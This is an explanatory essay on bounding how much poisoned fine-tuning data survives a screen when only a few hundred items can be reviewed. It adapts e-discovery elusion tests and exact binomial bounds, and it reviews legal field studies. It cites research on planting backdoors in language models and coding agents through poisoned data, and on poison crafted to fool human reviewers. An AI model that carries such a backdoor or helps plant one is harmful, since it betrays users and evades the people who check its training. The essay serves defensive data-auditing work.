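# Estimating how much poisoned training data survives screening when people can review only a little of it

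## What is being estimated

Data poisoning is the planting or altering of training data so that an AI model trained on it will behave wrongly. A poisoned item is one document or training example that an attacker has planted or altered for this purpose. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains some trigger, such as an odd phrase. Attackers have many opportunities because developers scrape text from public websites. Developers may also gather data for later training stages from large numbers of people, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets can hijack coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, and make them execute malicious code. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues,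 2026) reports that poison amounting to 0.1% of a pretraining corpus left a backdoor that survived later training on clean data, and that poison had some effect even at one part in 200,000.

Testing the finished model is an unreliable way to catch a backdoor, because ordinary evaluations can miss a behaviour that stays dormant until its trigger appears (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). So curators, the people who assemble training data, try to remove the poison before training starts. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the standard defences, alongside measures during training and repairs after it. A screen is any filter, classifier or review step that removes suspected poison from a corpus.

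No screen is perfect, and NIST warns that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult". In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), security agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain say they want curators to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work, but acknowledge that prescribing precise filtering methods is impractical for now. This leaves open what evidence curators should provide when people can read only a few hundred items.

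### The table of counts

Suppose a curator has 1,000,000 examples for fine-tuning, which means training an already capable model further on worked examples, usually requests paired with good replies. Poisoning is a realistic worry because, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically depend on crowd workers or open-source communities for such examples and have difficulty vetting them. The curator's screen marks 20,000 examples as suspect (the flagged pool) and lets through the other 980,000 (the passed pool). The curator then has capacity for 300 human reviews.

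Suppose that 1,000 of the examples are poisoned and that the screen caught 900 of them. Both numbers are invented for the arithmetic, and a real curator would know neither.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pool | 900 | 19,100 | 20,000 |
| Passed pool | 100 | 979,900 | 980,000 |
| Whole corpus | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 100 poisoned items in the passed pool are the surviving items. The model will train on them, so the task is to estimate their number, or at least find an upper bound for it.

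Prevalence is the share of a set of items that is poisoned. In the whole corpus, it is 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of all poisoned items that the screen caught, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Elusion is the share of the passed pool that is poisoned, here 100 in 980,000, or roughly 0.01%.

A real curator starts with only the right-hand column. Reading flagged items helps fill in the top row but not the row beneath it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this for any kind of screen in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Suppose two corpora have identical flagged pools, but the passed pool contains no poison in the first corpus and is entirely poisoned in the second. A reviewer who reads only flagged items sees the same thing in both cases, so any upper limit the reviewer can justify on the number of surviving poisoned items has to cover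 the second corpus too. The only such limit is the size of the whole passed pool, which the curator already knew. Finding a lot of poison among the flagged items is therefore not, by itself, evidence that little got through.

### What lawyers do about the same problem

Lawyers have worked on a version of this problem for years, under the name electronic discovery. In a US civil lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents, including emails and files, that are relevant to the other side's requests. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, explain that the law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one, at a cost in proportion to the amount in dispute. A large company can hardly read everything. They cite one review of 1.6 million documents that took 225 lawyers nearly 2,000 hours each. So the parties search by keyword or use technology-assisted review, in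 which a classifier trained on reviewers' decisions selects the documents they read next, and at some point they stop. The unread documents may still include relevant ones, and the party that searched has to show that it missed little.

Lawyers' confidence is a poor guide to how many of the relevant documents they have found. Oard and Webber describe a study by Blair and Maron, who had lawyers in a real case search until they were confident of having found 75% of the relevant documents. The same lawyers then read a sample of the documents the search had not retrieved, which showed that the true figure was around 20%. Courts have come to expect more than confidence. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article on the blog of an association for e-discovery specialists, quotes a US magistrate judge in litigation over insulin prices, who held that a defendant must convince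 the court that its method of validating the search is reasonable.

The legal terms mostly carry over directly to poisoned data. A relevant document corresponds to a poisoned item, the documents the search finds correspond to the flagged pool, and the documents it discards, which lawyers sometimes call the null set, correspond to the passed pool. Prevalence, recall and elusion keep their definitions. Lawyers estimate elusion with an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. A curator can do the same with data that passed the screen. A lawyer hands over what the search finds and a curator throws it away, but the arithmetic is the same because in both cases the serious mistake is leaving an item in the larger pool.

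The roles correspond less closely. The curator is like the party that searches, and whoever trains on the data is roughly like the party that must trust the search, but there is usually no judge. The NSA and its partners suggest that users of third-party data should consider demanding a formal certificate that it is free from known compromised data, which is a much weaker assurance than a limit on how much unknown poison remains.

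Two differences matter more than that one, and they bear on how far results from legal documents can carry over.

Poison is far rarer than the relevant documents lawyers search for. When researchers screen medical literature, using much the same methods as lawyers, anywhere from under 1% to 35% of the candidates are relevant. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of their largest model's training text. If 1% of a pool is relevant, a random sample of 300 will contain about three relevant documents for the lawyer to count. In the table above, 100 poisoned items survive among 980,000. A random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 97 times in 100, so the curator will nearly always have to estimate from a count of zero.

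Someone may also be hiding the poisoned items. Opponents in a lawsuit argue over the search, and one of them may have a motive to search badly, but most of the employees who wrote the emails were not trying to get past a classifier. A poisoner may be trying to do that, and to fool human reviewers as well. The NSA and its partners mention subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers and still affect what a machine learns. Such edits could lower reviewer sensitivity, the chance that a reviewer who reads a poisoned item recognises it as poisoned. Legal reviewers make mistakes too, but seldom because a document's author set out to fool them. Much of the statistical theory assumes perfect reviewers. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explicitly assume that every label is correct for their main guarantees, and relax this assumption only for a limited case.

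### High recall and few surviving items

Lawyers tend to state their goals as recall. Oard and Webber report that the search protocol in one case, *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, set 75% as acceptable. A curator should be wary of doing the same, because the number of poisoned items that survive screening depends on how many the corpus held as well as on recall. A screen with 99% recall lets through 1,000 poisoned items if the corpus held 100,000, and 10 if it held 1,000. A screen with 50% recall also lets through 10 if the corpus held only 20.

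Two identities connect the quantities:

surviving items = (1 − recall) × poisoned items in the whole corpus

surviving items = elusion × items in the passed pool

Both are always true, but elusion is the more useful measure because multiplying it by the size of the passed pool, which anyone can count, gives the number of surviving poisoned items. Recall can't be converted this way because nobody knows how many poisoned items the corpus held at the start. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari find that a random sample of the excluded items is enough to put an upper limit on the amount missed, while a guarantee about recall also needs information about how much the screen caught.

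The multiplication matters because elusion in a large pool looks tiny however well or badly the screen worked. Oard and Webber warn that where relevant documents are few, a search could find none of them and still have low elusion. Suppose the curator's screen had flagged 20,000 clean examples and missed all 1,000 poisoned ones. Elusion would be only about 0.1%, but recall would be zero. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a less extreme example, in which 1% of all items are relevant and an audit guarantees that missed relevant items make up no more than 0.5% of the total. Recall could still be as low as 50%.

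So a poor screen can still produce a low elusion figure, and a screen with high recall can still leave a lot of poison in the corpus. Which measure to estimate depends on the decision. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest that the absolute amount of relevant material left behind may matter in legal discovery, and observe that people who screen studies for systematic reviews usually ask for recall. A curator deciding whether to train on this particular corpus needs the absolute number of surviving poisoned items. The model will be trained on those items whatever share of the original poison they make up, and the curator has to compare their number with a tolerance, the number he or she is prepared to accept. Recall is more useful when the curator is choosing a screen to run on next month's data, where the amount of poison may be quite different.

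### Three hundred reviews

A budget of 300 reviews covers only about one passed item in 3,300. Oard and Webber report that reviewers averaged 20 to 25 documents an hour in three years of the Legal Track, a public series of tests of legal search methods. At 20 an hour, 300 reviews take 15 hours, while the whole passed pool would take 49,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Fine-tuning examples may be quicker to read than corporate emails, but even at ten times the speed, the whole pool would take one person two and a half years.

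There are five views on how a curator should use so small a budget. The first is that the curator should draw all 300 items at random from the passed pool and state a 95% upper bound on the surviving poisoned items, meaning a number calculated by a rule whose result falls below the true value in at most 5% of samples. The second is that the curator should test the whole screening process, including the reviewers' reading, because errors can enter at any step. Reviewers would then read items from both pools without being told what the screen decided. The third is that purely random review wastes effort, and that the curator should use existing information, such as the screen's suspicion scores, to learn more from each review. The fourth is that spot checks, meaning informal looks at some items without random selection or without a stated bound, are enough if the curator combines them with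 sensible rules of thumb. The fifth is that reviewers may be unable to recognise well-made poison, so the curator would do better to establish where each item came from and who had the chance to change it.

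## Sampling the data that passed and stating an upper bound

Using all 300 reviews on a random sample of the passed pool requires the curator to assume very little. If the sample is random and the reviewers recognise poison when they read it, a short calculation turns their findings into an upper bound on the number of poisoned items that survive. The bound holds however well or badly the screen works and wherever the attacker put the poison, and anyone who doubts the curator can repeat the calculation. But the bound is large. In the running example, even if all 300 reviewed items are clean, the curator can say only that at most about 9,700 poisoned items survive.

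### From a clean sample to a bound

Write M for the unknown number of surviving items, N0 for the size of the passed pool (980,000) and n for the number of items read (300). Suppose to begin with that reviewers put each item back before drawing the next. Every draw then has a chance p = M/N0 of turning up poison, and the chance that all n draws are clean is

(1 − p)^n

The table gives this chance for several values of M.

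| Surviving items | Chance that 300 random reviews find none |
|---|---|
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 74% |
| 5,000 | 22% |
| 9,737 | 5% |
| 20,000 | 0.2% |

A curator who gets a clean sample can rule out 20,000 surviving items, because a clean sample would then be a freak result. The curator can't rule out 1,000, because a clean sample would be the normal result. The 95% upper bound is the point where the chance has dropped to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

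p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300 this is 0.994%, and 0.994% of 980,000 is about 9,737 items.

If reviewers find poison, the same reasoning applies, but the calculation has more terms. The curator finds the largest p that still gives a 5% chance of seeing that many poisoned items or fewer. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari build their audits on it. One poisoned item among the 300 raises the bound to about 15,400, and two raise it to about 20,400.

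In practice nobody puts items back. When reviewers draw without replacement, the chance of a clean sample is the number of ways to choose n items from the clean ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n items from the whole pool:

C(N0 − M, n) / C(N0, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This expression is called the hypergeometric form, and the earlier one the binomial form. *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (2026) uses the hypergeometric form to calculate the probability that a random audit of stored data hits a corrupted block. The curator's bound is 9,735, the largest M for which the hypergeometric expression is at least 5%.

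That is only two items lower than the binomial answer. Each clean item removed from the pool leaves the remainder slightly richer in poison, so a long clean run is slightly less likely than the binomial formula implies. A curator who uses that formula after a clean sample therefore errs on the safe side, as *SignalCount* (2026) points out in describing a system that estimates how many database records match a query. The difference matters only when the sample is a sizeable fraction of the pool.

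The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so after n clean reviews you can work out the bound on p in your head as roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, for any series of more than 30 patients. For 300 clean reviews, the rule gives a bound of 1%, or 9,800 items.

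The bound would be about 7,500 items at 90% confidence and about 14,900 at 99%. The number of reviews matters more than the confidence level, and halving the bound takes about twice as many reviews. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to false alarms from detectors of machine-written text and calculates that getting the bound below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean reviews. In the passed pool, 0.1% is 980 items.

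The 95% describes how often the rule works over many random samples. It is not the probability that fewer than 9,735 items survive in this particular pool, which would require some prior belief about how much poison there was. The bound is also not an estimate of how much poison there is. In the invented corpus 100 items survive, so the bound is nearly a hundred times the true number, and every sample the curator could draw would give a bound at least that high.

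A clean sample is good evidence that the screen has not failed badly. If 1% or more of the passed pool were poisoned, reviewing 300 documents would turn up some of the poison at least 95% of the time. But a clean sample is weak evidence about small amounts, and the upper bound of 9,735 poisoned documents is far above the 250 that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor.

### Why the attacker's choices do not matter

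Neither formula depends on which items are poisoned. The attacker might hide all the poison among cooking questions, spread it evenly, or write it so that the screen gives it the lowest suspicion scores in the corpus. In each case, the chance of missing the poison depends only on how much there is, because the only randomness is in the curator's draw, which is equally likely to pick any set of 300 items.

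The hypergeometric bound also holds when the poison is clustered, even if it all comes from one contributor in near-identical copies, because the curator is sampling at random from a fixed pool. *Two Conformal Constructions* warns that documents with a shared author can invalidate its own bound, which concerns the error rate on future documents and assumes that the sampled ones are independent of each other. The hypergeometric bound would fail if the curator saved time by sampling whole files or whole contributors and then counted every item in them as a separate random draw.

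Election auditors reason in the same way. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) models the audit as a game in which an adversary controls everything about the reported count that the auditor doesn't trust. The adversary makes its choices before the audit begins, and the auditor's guarantee depends only on the random selection of ballots.

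A study of electricity grids shows that a cut-off tuned on past data can fail when conditions change, and that a fresh random sample can correct it. Grid operators need to know which single line failures would overload the rest of the network, but fully simulating every possible failure is slow, so they use a fast approximation to decide which ones to skip. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) tuned a cut-off on past data so that at most 15% of the skipped cases would be dangerous. When operating conditions shifted, the true figure reached 50% to 86% on two of the three test networks. Manoharan then set the cut-off using full simulations of a small random sample of the current cases, and the rate stayed within the limit on all three networks. With this method, a poor approximation required extra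 simulations but no longer made the result unsafe.

Nobody was attacking those grids. A curator has even more reason to distrust a screen's past record when a poisoner changes tactics on purpose. The argument from random sampling is the same in both cases.

The corpus must be final before the curator draws the sample, since anyone who can add items afterwards can add poison that had no chance of selection. The draw must also be unpredictable. *Split Tallies* (2026) proves a similar result for database audits, where a party that knows the auditor's random choices in advance has a strategy that always passes while giving a wrong answer. A poisoner who knew which 300 items the reviewers would read could leave those alone. The safe order is therefore to freeze the corpus and then generate the random numbers. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise any poison they read, and poison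 they miss would make the stated bound too low.

### What a cleverer audit could gain

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove two results that limit how much a better choice of which 300 items to read could lower the figure of 9,735.

Reading flagged items can't establish an upper bound on how much poison got through the screen, as the comparison of two corpora with identical flagged pools shows. This holds even if the auditor reads every flagged item, knows the screen's decision on every item in the corpus, has unlimited unlabelled data and can make random choices.

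The proof depends on requiring the bound to hold for every possible arrangement of poison. A curator who assumes that the screen catches a known share of all poison can get a smaller bound from the flagged pool, but the labels don't support that bound without the assumption.

The other result says how many items from the passed pool an auditor has to read. Suppose the auditor wants to certify that fewer than m poisoned items survive. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari ask for two things:

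- If m or more items survive, the auditor wrongly certifies with probability at most δ.
- If no poison survives, the auditor certifies with probability at least 1 − β.

The second condition excludes auditors who stay safe by never certifying anything. Any auditor who meets both must, when the passed pool is in fact clean, read on average at least

(1 − β − δ) × N0/m

items from it. This holds even if the auditor chooses each item in the light of what the earlier ones showed, and even if all the labels in the flagged pool are free.

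The proof compares two audits that use the same random choices. In the first, the passed pool is clean, and the auditor reads T items and usually certifies it. In the second, m items picked at random from the pool have been poisoned. An auditor who doesn't read any of those m sees the same data as before and certifies again, wrongly. Each item read has an m/N0 chance of being one of the m, so the chance that T reads include at least one is at most T × m/N0. If T is small, the auditor will usually miss them all and will wrongly certify more often than δ allows. To keep the rate of wrong certification within δ, the average T must be at least the stated minimum.

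Plain random sampling comes within a factor of about three of this minimum. It needs roughly (N0/m) × ln(1/δ) clean reviews, which is 3 × N0/m at δ = 0.05. The theorem's minimum, for an auditor who always passes a clean pool, is 0.95 × N0/m. Taken at face value, this gap means that a better scheme might certify an upper bound of around 3,100 surviving items from 300 reviews.

An auditor who always passes a clean pool can't state a smaller upper bound than random sampling gives. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's simple formula seems to allow one because it adds up the separate chances of a hit, which overstates the chance that T reads hit something. With the exact chance, the minimum rises to what random sampling already achieves. An auditor who reads 300 items and always passes a clean pool therefore can't state a valid bound below 9,735, even by reading the most or least suspicious items first.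 A smaller bound requires outside knowledge, such as a limit on where an attacker could have put the poison.

Both theorems assume that reviewers label every item correctly. They also assume that, in the worst case, every item in the passed pool is equally likely to be poisoned. This is appropriate if the attacker may know the screen, but perhaps too pessimistic if the attacker doesn't.

### Fixing the screen and the audit rule in advance

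Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume that the curator settles both the screen and the rule for the audit before anyone looks at the audit's labels. Curators are more likely to break this assumption by accident than any of the others.

Suppose reviewers find two poisoned items among the 300, and both contain the same odd phrase. The curator adds the phrase to the screen, which now catches both, and reports that the other 298 reviewed items are clean. A bound of about 9,800, calculated from 298 clean reviews, would be invalid. The curator built the new screen to fit this sample, so the sample was certain to look clean afterward and gives no reliable information about poison that lacks the phrase. The only valid bound is the one for the old screen, about 20,400.

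Improving the screen was still the right thing to do. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow the curator to use the opened labels in designing the next screen, as long as a fresh sample then tests it. Even knowing only whether the last screen passed counts as having seen the labels. (Drawing fresh samples until one comes out clean creates a bias of its own.)

A curator can validly use an audit to choose between several screens if all of them are specified before the audit begins. This helps when the curator is unsure how strict to be, since a stricter screen lets less poison through but discards more good data. The simplest method is to divide the 5% risk of error among the candidates. Certifying an elusion of at most 1% takes 299 clean reviews for a single screen. With ten screens, it takes 528 for each, which is less than double.

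If the curator has also fixed the tolerance in advance, and each stricter screen flags everything that the looser ones do, the tests don't need to share the 5% chance of error. The curator tests the strictest screen first, moves to progressively looser ones until a test fails, and keeps the last screen that passed. Because each looser screen lets through at least as much poison as the one before it, the curator can go wrong only by passing the first screen that exceeds the tolerance, and that test has at most a 5% chance of error. All the tests may use the same sample.

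### Bounding recall from two samples

A curator who is choosing a screen for future data may want to know its recall, and that requires a sample from each pool. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine a lower bound L on the number of poisoned items in the flagged pool with an upper bound U on the number in the passed pool:

recall ≥ L / (L + U)

Each bound can fail, so the curator divides the 5% risk between them, for instance 2.5% each.

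Suppose the curator splits the 300 reviews evenly, and reviewers find 30 poisoned items among 150 flagged ones and none among 150 passed ones. (This is an easier case than the earlier table, where under 5% of the flagged pool was poisoned.) The obvious estimate is that 4,000 of the 20,000 flagged items are poisoned and none of the passed items are, so estimated recall is 100%.

The guaranteed figure is very different. Finding 30 in 150 supports a lower bound of about 13.9% on the poisoned share of the flagged pool, so L is about 2,780. Finding none in 150 supports an upper bound of about 2.43% on the passed pool, so U is about 23,800. Then

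recall ≥ 2,780 / (2,780 + 23,800) ≈ 10%

The guaranteed recall is low because the passed pool is 49 times the size of the flagged pool, so a small uncertainty about the passed pool's poisoned share becomes a large number of items. Moving reviews from the flagged pool to the passed pool helps a little. With 60 flagged and 240 passed items, and the same proportions of poison, the guaranteed recall rises to about 13%. Even if the curator knew that the flagged pool held 4,000 poisoned items and spent all 300 reviews on the passed pool, a clean result would guarantee a recall of only 29%. Guaranteeing 90% would take about 6,600 clean reviews.

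The method does much better on the kind of problem people usually want it for. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, a search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers check 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant ones, then check 300 of the rest and find none. That is enough to guarantee a recall of 85%, because the excluded pool is little more than twice the size of the selected one.

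Some evaluators of legal searches have reported narrower confidence intervals by assuming that estimated recall follows a normal distribution. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, tested that method on simulated searches whose true recall was known. In simulations modelled on e-discovery, the method's 95% intervals contained the true recall 86% of the time on average. Two standard corrections changed that figure to 90% and 83%.

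The method goes most wrong when reviewers find no relevant documents in the sample of unretrieved documents. It estimates uncertainty from the variation within the sample, and such a sample has none, so the interval for recall becomes 100% plus or minus zero. Webber also found that the method gave one team in the 2009 Legal Track an upper limit of 107% recall.

Poisoned data would be a harder case for this method than any in Webber's simulations, where at least 0.3% of each collection was relevant. In the original table, 100 poisoned items survive and the true recall is 90%. If reviewers read 150 items from each pool, the passed sample contains no poison more than 98% of the time. Whenever that happens and the flagged sample contains any poison, the method reports a recall of exactly 100% with no uncertainty, so a nominal 95% interval would miss the true recall at least 98 times in 100.

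Webber recommends a different approximation, which starts from a weak prior assumption about each pool and updates it on the sample. Its coverage averaged 95% in all three sets of simulations. Average coverage is a reasonable aim for someone comparing many searches, but it is less useful to a curator facing an attacker, who may have made this corpus one of the cases where the approximation performs badly. Webber notes that anyone who needs guaranteed coverage must use an exact method.

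Webber also points out that people who check their own searches and report only an estimate have an incentive to read less, since a small sample is less likely to turn up something they missed. Reporting an exact upper bound reverses this incentive. After 50 clean reviews, the curator would have to report that as many as 57,000 poisoned items may have survived, and each further clean review lowers that bound.

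### An audit of real exclusions

Li, Sha and Chen (2026) carried out this kind of audit in *TensorBound*, a study of a class of bugs in AI compilers, the software that turns a model's calculations into instructions for chips. They used language models to screen 7,509 public bug reports and security records, and the models excluded 6,729. To find out what the models had missed, the researchers fixed their definitions and then drew 600 of the excluded records at random. Two people independently read all 600 without seeing the models' decisions.

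Reviewers found four bugs of the kind they wanted in the sample of excluded items. Scaled up to all the exclusions, that suggests the screen missed 45, with an exact 95% interval of 14 to 111. People had already confirmed 264 such bugs among the items the screen kept, so estimated recall was 85.5%, with an interval of 70.4% to 95.0%.

The 600 records came in three batches of 200, and the first batch contained no missed bugs. If the team had stopped there, the simple estimate would have been that the models missed nothing, but the exact 95% upper bound would have been 98 missed bugs. The estimate from the full audit is 45, which is below that bound.

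The audit's pass mark, that at least 95% of the exclusions were correct, was easier to meet than it sounds. It allowed 336 of the 6,729 exclusions to be wrong, and missing that many records would have meant a recall of 44%. The actual result was far better than the pass mark required. A curator who set a similar target for a pool of 980,000 would be accepting up to 49,000 poisoned items.

Li and colleagues also had a much easier pool to audit. It had no attacker and only 6,729 records, and they read 9% of them. Four finds in 600 reviews of the curator's passed pool would put the upper end of the same interval at about 16,600 items. Outsiders can check Li and colleagues' arithmetic but not their sample, because they published neither the list of sampled records nor the reviewers' individual decisions. A curator who wanted to convince a sceptical buyer would have to release both, along with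 proof that the corpus was frozen before the sample was drawn.

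## Testing every part of the screening process with blind review

An elusion test can find only the relevant documents that a search left among its discards. In technology-assisted review, for example, a reader may mark a relevant document as irrelevant, which removes it from the results, and a sample of the unread documents will never include it. Critics of elusion tests therefore want samples from every pile, read by someone who doesn't know which pile each document came from.

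Data screening can have the same weak point. When a filter flags 20,000 examples, most may be clean, so a curator may ask a person or a second model to review them and return the false alarms to the corpus. Any poison returned by mistake ends up in the training data, but a sample drawn only from examples the filter never flagged will miss it.

Losses also compound from one stage to the next. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) gives an example in which a keyword search keeps 70% of the relevant documents, a classifier keeps 80% of those, and readers keep 75% of what remains. Each stage looks tolerable, but the whole process finds only 42% of the relevant documents.

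### The eRecall shortcut

A shortcut called eRecall lets lawyers calculate recall from an elusion sample. In the version that saves the most work, they take the number of relevant documents found from the readers' own earlier decisions:

eRecall = documents marked relevant / (documents marked relevant + estimated relevant documents among the discards)

Douglas Forrest, writing for ACEDS, shows how badly this can go wrong with an invented collection of 5,000,000 documents. Readers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and never saw the other 4,000,000. A second reading of a sample from each pile gives these results:

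| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant in pile | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The shortcut uses only the last column and the readers' count, so it gives 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples, the process found 225,000 of an estimated 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%. (The article's table misprints the total as 530,000, but its calculation uses the right one.)

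Most of the fall comes from assuming that 40% of the documents marked irrelevant were in fact relevant. If the figure were 4%, recall would be 67%. The example proves that the shortcut can mislead, but not that it usually misleads by this much. Forrest has also advised plaintiffs in several large cases, and plaintiffs benefit from stricter tests of what defendants hand over.

Bill Dimm, who writes about e-discovery statistics, has a different objection, which applies even if readers never make mistakes. In *eRecall*, he considers a version that uses sampling to estimate how many relevant documents there are and how many of them the search discarded. He argues that this version takes just as much reading as the direct method to reach the same certainty. The direct method is to sample the whole collection, pick out the relevant documents and see what share of them the search had found.

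For example, suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 documents are relevant, and a search selects 20,000 documents, including 7,500 of the relevant ones, so its true recall is 75%. A random sample of 4,000 documents from the whole collection will contain about 40 relevant ones, and the recall estimated from them will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. If reviewers instead read 2,000 documents from the whole collection to estimate how many are relevant, and 2,000 of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed, they will find only about five missed documents, and the typical error will grow to about 12 points. The 2,000 documents from the whole collection could have given a direct estimate of recall without the second sample.

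Using the readers' earlier count as the total found leaves all 4,000 reviews for the discards, which appears to reduce the typical error slightly, to about 6 points. But this gain depends on treating the readers' count as exact, an assumption that fails in Forrest's example.

The direct method requires many reviews when relevant documents are rare, which explains the appeal of shortcuts. Dimm estimates the number of reviews needed as roughly 400 divided by the prevalence, which would be 400,000 at the running example's prevalence of 0.1%.

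### Ten barristers and a failed insurer

The best field evidence comes from a lawsuit in Ireland over the collapse of an insurance company, with about $1 billion at stake. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compares two review tools on 169,000 of the case's 300 million documents. One was a leading commercial product, and the other was developed by Grossman and Cormack, who also co-wrote the paper.

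Ten experienced barristers, paid at commercial rates, worked in pairs on ten topics. On each topic they read the documents the tool selected, and were to stop once fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three successive batches of 200. Grossman and Cormack's tool selected the documents it ranked highest, while the commercial tool selected 70% top-ranked documents, 20% lower-scoring ones and 10% random ones. The team then measured the commercial tool's recall in two ways. First, they used the elusion test that its maker recommended. Second, an independent reviewer read samples from every pile without knowing the earlier decisions. These samples consisted of ten groups of 400 documents that at least one tool had selected for the barristers, and 1,600 that neither had.

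The lawsuit settled before the team could finish, so the second measurement exists for only six topics. The same five researchers also described the project in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues), which gives the same elusion results but somewhat different figures for the full sample.

| Topic | Elusion test, original readers | Elusion test, other readers | Full blind sample, O'Halloran and colleagues | Full blind sample, Harbison and colleagues |
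|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% | 88% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% | 43% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% | 59% |

By the first paper's figures, the original readers' elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 points on five topics and understated it by 14 points on topic 4. By the second paper's figures, the overstatement was only one point on topic 3 but still 15 to 32 points on the other four of those five topics. The elusion test was therefore unreliable by either set of figures, and usually too optimistic, but the size of each gap is only approximate.

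Both groups read the same elusion sample, so the two columns of elusion results show the effect of changing the readers. On topic 9, it moved estimated recall from 91% to 40%, which is more than the gap between the elusion test and the blind sample. On topic 10, which has no full-sample figure, estimated recall moved from 89% to 15%. On topic 1, changing the readers made no difference, so the gap there must have another source, such as mistakes in the piles that the elusion test didn't cover. The experiment changed both the piles and the conditions of reading, so it doesn't show how much each usually matters.

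Harbison and colleagues blame incentives for part of the problem. People who read an elusion sample know that it is supposed to contain nothing relevant and that finding something will lower the score. Topic 6 was defined ambiguously, so readers could justify calling almost every document irrelevant, and the two elusion tests gave recall of 98% and 100%.

Independent readers can disagree, so their judgments can't be treated as the truth either. Pairs of barristers with the same briefing agreed on between 56% and 97% of the documents they both read, depending on the topic. On topic 5, one barrister judged 87% of his 42nd batch relevant, while a colleague's figure was 3%. Senior lawyers who checked the work disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

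### 100% or 64%

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a test in which a review got a perfect score on an elusion sample despite having missed about a third of the relevant documents. The test used 45,004 documents from a public archive of an opioid manufacturer's files. A document counted as relevant only if it concerned whether the company had obeyed federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. A team of 24 people spent 1,123 hours reviewing the documents with the help of a classifier. Separately, one lawyer spent 18 hours setting up and running a generative AI tool from the same software company as the classifier.

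An elusion sample, drawn from the documents the classifier had discarded, contained no relevant documents, which put the review team's recall at 100%. A subject expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, without seeing any earlier decisions, and marked 73 as relevant. The team had found 64% of those, and the AI tool had found 88%. The Redgrave researchers, quoted by ACEDS, explain that the team's 100% and 64% figures are both accurate, because the elusion sample checked only the classifier's discards, while the expert checked the classifier and the review team together.

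Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the classifier had passed 97% of the relevant documents to the readers. Those percentages imply that it surfaced 71 of the 73 and that readers then rejected 24 of them. So the elusion test was badly wrong about the review, although it was nearly right about the classifier. Readers' errors can also spread, because a classifier that learns from their decisions learns from the wrong ones too.

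The 64% estimate rests on only 73 relevant documents, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 52% to 75%. Some of the supposed misses may also be differences of opinion. The expert rejected 61% of the documents the team had marked relevant, so the two clearly interpreted the standard differently.

The study also doesn't show that the AI tool was better than the classifier. Cormack and Grossman point out that the team's documents had to pass both the classifier and a human reader, while the AI's had to pass only the AI. If both needed a reader's agreement, the figures would be 64% for the classifier and 59.5% for the AI. Without that requirement, they would be 97% and 88%.

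After the blind reading, the researchers showed the expert 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the AI had marked relevant, along with the AI's reasons. He changed ten of them to relevant. In *Results Are In*, a summary on the software company's website, Keeling, the study's lead author, takes this as a sign that AI can help an expert catch what he missed, and notes that the expert stood by most of his decisions.

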